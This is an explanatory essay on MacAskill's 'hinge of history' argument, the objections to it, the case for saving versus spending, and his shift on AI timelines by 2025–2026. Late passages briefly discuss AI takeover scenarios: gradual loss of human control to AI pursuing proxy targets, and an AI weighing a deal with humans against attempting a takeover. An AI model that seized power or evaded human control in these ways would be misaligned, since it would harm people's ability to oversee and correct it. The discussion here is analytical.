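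Shulman answered with a numerical example. In it, people at the real hinge can influence 10^60 future people, and later civilisations simulate them 10^50 times. People at an ordinary time can influence 10^55 and are simulated 10^42 times. Anyone who seems to be at the hinge is then far more likely to be simulated. But the simulated people reason like the real ones, so Shulman considered what happens if they all adopt the same strategy. The real people at the hinge still influence 10^60 people, 100,000 times as many as those at the ordinary time. The argument would work only if there were so many simulations that most of the value in history lay in them.

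His answer depends on treating the copies' decisions as one. If you count only what your own choice causes, you have to multiply the stakes by your chance of being real. That gives about 10^10 at the hinge and 10^13 at the ordinary time, which reverses the ranking. MacAskill replied with a similar point, that being simulated might be 1,000 times more likely at the most influential time than at the 20th most influential, without the stakes being 1,000 times higher. Another commenter objected that this reasoning leads to actions that nobody coordinating all the copies in advance would choose. The paper omits the simulation argument without explanation.

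### Growth and the single planet

Another commenter disagreed that the "outside view", meaning a judgement from base rates and long trends, supports scepticism about the hinge. Economic output has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over human history, and the growth rate has risen by three or four. If the growth rate rose tenfold again, output could grow by nine orders of magnitude in a century, more than in all of history. On a more conservative reading, there have been only two great accelerations, agriculture and the industrial revolution, and output grew roughly a hundredfold between them. Even on that reading, the commenter put the chance of another acceleration within the next century above 10%.

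In the paper, MacAskill calls fast growth the strongest argument for HH. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which can't last. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years the economy would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast progress also means that people are moving quickly through the possible inventions and are more likely to reach the critical ones. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth should therefore think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within our 10,000-year period. MacAskill credits the argument to a 2009 post by the economist Robin Hanson, and growth was already on MacAskill's list in 2019, so there is no record that the comment influenced him.

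MacAskill replies, as he does to arguments from earliness, that this argument doesn't single out the present century. A 10% probability spread evenly over 10,000 years is only 0.1% per century. He adds that rapid change makes long-term plans unreliable, which deprives longtermists of one of their advantages.

The first reply works if growth stays high for a while and then fades. It is much weaker if growth accelerates again, because a single century might then contain most of the important inventions still to come. MacAskill listed this possibility in the 2019 post, noting that the long-run trend suggested growth would reach its fastest rate ever fairly soon. The paper leaves this out and cites evidence that growth in the leading economies is slowing and that populations may shrink.

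The other argument MacAskill allows for HH is that everyone lives on one planet, which the post had already mentioned. In the paper he adds that civilisation is still small, so our resources are a large share of everything it has. This point is the main reason for the major update he allows. He probably added it partly because of the thread, since he had told Shulman that the post should have included it, but the paper cites no source.

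MacAskill's replies are strongest on the danger of living on a single planet. Asteroids pose a risk of about one in a hundred million a year, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth ones more than 10 km across. Almost two-thirds of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk comes from misaligned superintelligence, which could reach a second planet with little extra difficulty. On size and communication, MacAskill replies only that these conditions may last for thousands or tens of thousands of years. That is again a reason to doubt that this century is special, but it doesn't answer the case that the whole period is.

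### Which times we can send resources to

Gregory Lewis made the objection that changed the paper most visibly, and MacAskill credits him in a footnote. Lewis argued that if no money can reach people a million years from now, their influence doesn't matter for what we should do, and neither does that of people in the past. The post had already said that past times matter less because we can't send them anything. In the paper, MacAskill accepts that we should compare ourselves only with people our resources can reach, and states a weaker claim, Restricted-HH: we are among the very most influential of the people who will live over the coming 1,000 years.

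He still considers this unlikely. The arguments from growth and the single planet apply about equally to any time in the next few centuries. He notes that the Bostrom–Yudkowsky view of AI implies the stronger claim, so someone who retreats to the weaker claim has given up that view. He also warns against ruling out longer transfers entirely, because a fund that survived for more than 1,000 years might own a significant share of the world's wealth.

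The restriction weakens the base-rate argument more than MacAskill allows. Snodin imagines that the next 1,000 years contain one 20-year period in which altruists should spend instead of saving, so the prior that we are in it is 1 in 50. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of only about 5.4. Two independent clinical trials of the kind MacAskill used for comparison would provide more than that. Counting people instead of periods gives a lower prior, since a million out of a hundred billion is 1 in 100,000. But someone deciding whether to give now or later is choosing between times, so Snodin's calculation fits the decision better, even if his 20 years are only an illustration.

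MacAskill published the paper as a chapter of *Ethics and Existence* (2022), the Oxford volume on Parfit, with corrections to wording and spelling but no substantive changes. The chapter does not respond to the objections Shlegeris raised in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* in November 2020.

### Mogensen's reply

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejected both arguments in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), an *Analysis* article replying to the chapter. He first objected to the definition of HH, which includes the claim that an astronomical number of people will live. Anyone who knew HH to be true would therefore know that humanity was going to survive, and would see no urgency in preventing extinction this century. Parfit had meant nearly the opposite, since he thought of the hinge as the time when our survival is in doubt.

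Mogensen suggested requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. That means averaging the prior over the possible futures, as Kiely, whom Mogensen cites, had pointed out in the thread. If there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last, our prior of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude above the paper's prior of one in a million trillion. Getting from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 8,600, close to the one needed in the original post.

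MacAskill has a partial defence, because he attributes to Parfit only the conditional claim that we are among the most influential people ever *if* civilisation survives the next few centuries. The tiny prior still applies to that claim. But Kiely's objection applies here too, because the condition excludes short futures, which are the ones that might be lengthened by work on extinction risk.

Mogensen first objected that the inductive argument implies we are the most influential people so far, which is improbable on MacAskill's own way of setting priors. He then asked whose beliefs determine how much good someone in 1600 could do. MacAskill says that the probabilities are ours, yet he treats past people's ignorance as reducing their influence. Moral error raises a similar problem, because it affects what people choose, not how much good they could have done. Mogensen suggested a repair,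 which he credits to a referee and a colleague. We would imagine that past people had tried to do the most good, use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and use our own beliefs to judge the result.

He found no such fix for the distinction between direct spending and investment. MacAskill counts recruiting impartial altruists as investment, but treats shaping values through religious institutions as a possible opportunity for direct spending for someone in 1600. The reason for drawing the line there is unclear. Defining investment as spending for the sake of the distant future would not help, because everything longtermists do would then count as investment.

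Mogensen's last objection is that a rising trend in what direct spending can achieve doesn't by itself favour saving, because what investment can achieve may have risen too. If the two had always been equal, history would give us no reason to prefer one to the other. The argument is therefore missing a step, but the example works only if savings lose value before they are spent, through theft, failed institutions or heirs with other aims. Otherwise, as direct spending became more effective, investing money to spend later would achieve more than spending it immediately.

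## What the argument meant for AI risk, and why MacAskill changed his view

MacAskill drew firmer practical advice from the argument in 2020 than he had in 2019. In the 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he made no immediate claim about what anyone should do. He thought longtermists might well have to put significant resources into whatever would be best at a hinge, whether they gave a 30% or a 0.1% probability to living at one. He complained that almost nobody took seriously the alternative, which he called buck-passing: saving in a long-term foundation or building a movement, so that altruists at some more influential time have more to work with. In the 2020 paper, he argues that because we are unlikely to be living at the hinge of history, impartial altruists should generally invest instead of trying to do good immediately.

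Shulman objected in the comments that effective altruists were already saving most of what they had. He said that large donors kept most of their assets invested, that small donors' main asset was their future earnings, and that the whole movement was perhaps spending 1–2% of its resources a year, or less. MacAskill replied that he favoured a mixed strategy, with a significant share of effort going to near-term work. He agreed that the movement was mainly saving, but he thought this was unplanned and came mostly from a shortage of management capacity and the awkwardness of borrowing in order to give.

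### What 200 years of saving is worth

The case for waiting starts with investment returns. At 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold over 200 years (1.05^200). If nothing else changed, spending now would be better only if a dollar did more than 17,000 times as much good today as a dollar would then.

But the world economy grows too, and influence may depend on your share of it. MacAskill writes that if investments grow one percentage point faster than the economy, the saver's share rises about sevenfold in 200 years. On that measure, today's opportunities need to be only about seven times better than those in 200 years.

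The fund also has to survive. MacAskill argued in the thread that a small donor could earn at least 2% a year and that the annual chance of losing the money was lower than that. Another commenter was surprised that he seemed to worry mainly about someone seizing the funds, and thought value drift was a bigger problem. In value drift, the people in charge of the money gradually come to want something else. Limited data on two groups of people suggested annual losses of 11% and 18% over five years. The commenter expected the rate for individuals to fall later, but guessed that charities keep their founding values for only about a decade after their founders leave.

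The effect on the sum is drastic. The table assumes a 5% return and a constant annual chance that the fund becomes worthless to its founder's cause.

| Annual chance of losing the fund | Average value of 1 unit after 200 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 17,000 |
| 1% | about 2,300 |
| 2% | about 300 |
| 4.8% | about 1 |
| 10% | about 1/82,000 |

Even at the 1% annual risk in the second row, a fund has an 87% chance of failing within 200 years. MacAskill thought effective altruists could do better than most foundations by writing a precise doctrine such as classical utilitarianism into a constitution, choosing successors carefully and spreading the money across countries. He also noted that some drift is improvement, since later trustees may understand better than the founders what is worth doing. The commenter answered that religious groups had explicit creeds and planned successions too, and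 that very few institutions of any kind had kept their core values for a century. Nobody in the exchange gave an example of a fund that had achieved the low failure rates the argument depends on.

Lewis found a different weakness. If the prior is as low as MacAskill says, even people who live at the hinge will not believe it, and they will keep saving their money. Waiting works only if later altruists can recognise a hinge when they reach one, and the evidence may never be good enough for that. Lewis suggested spending heavily whenever the signs are unusually strong, even if they are far from decisive. Suppose the prior for a given decade is one in a million and the evidence raises the probability to 1%. If you don't expect to see a probability that high again for a thousand years, perhaps you should drop everything else and work on the immediate danger.

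MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that he accepted the principle that nobody needs high confidence to act, and that what matters is how today's credence compares with what it could be in 20 or 50 years. But he disagreed about how rare the present evidence is. He rejected the "monomaniacal focus" on the present because someone whose credence reaches 1% today should expect it to reach 1% again within a century.

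### Why a low credence can still favour work on AI

A simple example shows how much depends on the alternative. Suppose that a unit spent on AI safety does 10,000 units of good if we live at the hinge and none if we don't, while a unit given to an ordinary charity reliably does 1. If the chance that we live at the hinge is 1%, the expected value of the AI work is

0.01 × 10,000 = 100

That is a hundred times better than the charity. Even at 0.1%, the bottom of MacAskill's 2019 range, it is ten times better. He said in the post that when the stakes are this large, a small chance may be enough to put work on extinction or lock-in ahead of anything with only short-run benefits.

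Now compare AI safety with saving. Suppose the money grows tenfold and has a probability q of reaching a later hinge intact, in the hands of people who recognise it. If that later hinge offers equally good opportunities, the expected value of saving is

0.99 × q × 10 × 10,000 = 99,000q

This is greater than 100 whenever q is above about 0.1%. So the 1% credence is easily enough to favor AI safety over ordinary charity, but not over saving the money, unless saving is almost hopeless. The hinge argument therefore weakens the case for spending longtermist money on AI safety much more than the case that AI safety matters.

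The example also treats every unit as equally productive, so the answer is all or nothing. With diminishing returns, the best plan is a mixture. Shulman noted that if each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good (logarithmic returns), a period ten times as influential should get ten times the spending, and the others should still get some.

### The inference against Bostrom and Yudkowsky

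MacAskill also used the argument against an account of AI he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which whoever can affect the arrival of superintelligence is more influential than anyone before or since. This account entails HH, so MacAskill argues that anyone who finds HH too hard to believe must reject the account as well. The inference is valid, because a claim cannot be more probable than something it entails.

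A defender of the account could weaken the claim and say only that we live at an enormously influential time, not the most influential one. MacAskill replies that this gives up the account, which treats the arrival of superintelligence as the decisive moment for everything afterwards and leaves no room for a more important one. The weaker claim would also change what longtermists should do, because if some later time is more influential, they have an obvious reason to pass their resources on to it.

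The account's weak point is that it may not entail HH, which is about people alive now and what they can achieve. MacAskill describes superintelligence as arriving "in the coming decades or centuries", and if it arrives in 2200, the most influential people are probably not us. If it arrives soon but nobody can steer it, nobody is very influential. The argument for HH needs three claims: superintelligence will settle the future, it will come in our lifetimes, and altruists today can change how it goes. Someone who gave these claims probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the ones before, would give all three together only a 1% chance, while still thinking it as likely as not that superintelligence will settle the future.

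Part of the argument doesn't apply to scenarios in which AI takes over slowly. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that many people in AI safety no longer based their case on a sudden takeover. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, expected AI systems to gain power gradually while pursuing measurable targets that don't quite match what people want. If that process takes a century and involves 10 billion people, no small group has to be exceptionally influential. The prior probability of being among the most influential 10 billion people out of a hundred trillion is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 million for the top million.

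That is still a low prior, and if humanity permanently lost control, one century would have determined the course of all later ones. The problem disappears entirely only if AI matters about as much as electricity did and later generations can still change course. In the interview, MacAskill found it more plausible that every century influences the future a little than that one moment decides everything.

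### MacAskill on AI in 2020

In a question session on the Forum shortly before that interview, MacAskill said his estimate of existential risk in the 21st century had fallen from 20% to 1%. This alarmed many people who knew him. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had reached the first figure by deferring to others, particularly Ord, and had started to work out his own view while preparing a book on longtermism.

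His reasons were mostly general. He thought the risk over the past century was 0.1% at most. He also argued that governments have a huge incentive to prevent extinction. Even if the United States cared only about its own 300 million citizens, removing one percentage point of risk would be worth many trillions of dollars to it. He thought people tend to be too cautious about new technology except in wartime, and he attributed 90% of the risk to wartime. Wiblin thought that 99% confidence in survival was too high and that AI alone contributed more than 1% risk, but he found the estimate very plausible with AI set aside.

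MacAskill agreed that AI no longer stood out as it once had. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the danger comes from an already powerful agent that takes a command literally. Deep learning seemed different to him, because developers start with a dumb system, make it smarter in stages and can watch how it behaves. He knew that researchers had newer arguments, but Christiano's were in a couple of blog posts, and MacAskill wanted a thorough public case before he changed his mind much. In the Forum session he still called work on AI extremely important, because society was doing far too little whether the risk was 1% or 20%. He thought AI would probably not bring a new era of faster growth within the next century.

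MacAskill pointed out that these doubts about the case for AI risk were separate from the hinge argument. They led him to spread his concern more widely, to great-power war, totalitarianism and genetic engineering, whereas doubting that we live at the hinge led him to favour saving for later. He didn't see why doubting the hinge claim should lead to broad projects such as improving governance now. His credence in that claim stayed below 10% even after he accounted for the specific arguments about AI. He thought it would be "very bad" for effective altruism to stake everything on AI arriving soon, and wanted the movement to plan for influence over centuries.

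### What had changed by 2025

Five years later, Wiblin asked him about the argument again on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation MacAskill co-founded. By then, MacAskill took seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive within three to five years and that an explosion in AI capabilities would soon follow.

He explained the change by contrasting the outside view, which he had relied on, with the inside view, which starts from a model of how the particular thing works. Since making the argument, he had been checking informally which approach predicted better, and he thought that inside-view reasoners in his own community had consistently been right. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously could see that it would change the world. His other examples were the timing of the vaccines, the growth of solar power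 and the progress of AI as developers scaled it up. Some of the inside-view reasoners had bet their own money and earned far more than the market.

This record addresses the main premise of the "fishiness" argument, that there is no evidence people reason reliably about such things. But the record is thin, because MacAskill named successes without counting failures, and he said he wished he had kept score more formally. The successes were also forecasts that could be checked within a few years. Skill at seeing where an exponential curve leads is a good reason to trust someone about AI progress, but a weaker reason to trust them about whether any later century will matter more than this one. MacAskill also acknowledged that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, tend to take the outside view and do not share his conclusions.

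His second reason was that the evidence about AI had improved. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability that would let AI speed up its own development. Researchers had also documented rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

The third was an argument about investment. AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so AI progress over the next five to ten years should be unusually fast compared with any other decade. In the paper, he had answered the argument from economic growth by saying that it didn't single out the present from the next few thousand years. The argument from investment does single out the present, but it shows only that AI progress will be unusually fast, not that altruists have unusual influence over the result.

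MacAskill dated his original argument to 2017, two years before the post. He may have misspoken or been thinking of earlier work. The discrepancy makes little difference to the test, because the pandemic began after both dates, although it was well under way when he published the paper.

The programme described his change of mind more strongly than he did. It called him "wrong(ish)" in a chapter heading and said in its summary that he now believed humanity was entering one of its most critical periods ever. In his answer to Wiblin, MacAskill called the next five or ten years "a special time" because of the growth in investment. He gave no new probability for HH, and he did not say that we are among the most influential people out of an astronomical number. Even the programme's wording is weaker than HH, since a period can be one of the most critical without its people being among the million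 most influential ever.

Another remark in the interview counts against his inductive argument. MacAskill had attended the seminars for *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and thought them "pie-in-the-sky". He now said he had turned out to be wrong, because that early work had been enormously influential. Shulman had made the same point about founding a field, arguing that a few people can achieve a great deal before others arrive, even though they know much less than their successors will.

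### The work at Forethought

MacAskill called his new subject "AGI preparedness". He and his colleagues ask what problems would follow if AI compressed at least a century of technological development into a decade, and which of those problems people are neglecting. Human institutions would not speed up to match. If the last century had happened ten times faster, for example, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

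If aligned superintelligence is only years away, people could leave most of the problems for it to solve. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this was right in many cases but not all, and he thinks some decisions will come before it arrives. He had once reasoned the same way about leaving problems to wiser descendants, though that wait would have been much longer.

By 2026 he was working on the character of AI systems, meaning the dispositions companies train into them. He told 80,000 Hours that AIs will advise heads of state, run militaries and help to build their successors, while a handful of people at a few companies decide how they behave. He is especially concerned with rare cases, such as a constitutional crisis or an attempt to seize power. Character might matter even if alignment fails, because an AI that dislikes risk may prefer a deal with humans to an attempted takeover. He considers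 it an open empirical question whether an AI that only obeys would be safer than one with some concern for society.

This is mostly direct work, and his reasons for it fit his old definition of influence, since few people are involved and the decisions may set precedents for superintelligence. But his choice of work doesn't show that he accepts HH, because someone with a low credence in HH can reasonably work on AI if saving looks unpromising, as in the earlier example.

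### The evidence he had asked for

MacAskill's objection that the case for a hinge was informal, with no data and few trends behind it, no longer holds for AI capabilities. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. It was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

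These measurements answer the objection for only one of the three claims that HH depends on. They raise the probability that very capable AI will arrive in our lifetimes, but they provide little evidence about whether it will settle the future permanently or whether altruists can steer it. In the earlier example, raising the probability of the second claim from 20% to 90% increases the total from 1% to 4.5%, and raising it to 100% would increase the total only to 5%.

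Forecasters still disagree about the timing. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports a median answer of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The milestone is demanding, but these dates are decades later than the three-to-five-year timeline MacAskill was taking seriously in 2025.

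Even if AI doesn't settle the important questions until 2047, investing money to spend later has much less advantage than it would over centuries. Money invested at 5% from 2026 grows about 2.8-fold by 2047, compared with 17,000-fold over two centuries. To match waiting, money spent now needs to do only about three times as much good as the same amount spent just before 2047, and that can be true even if HH is false.
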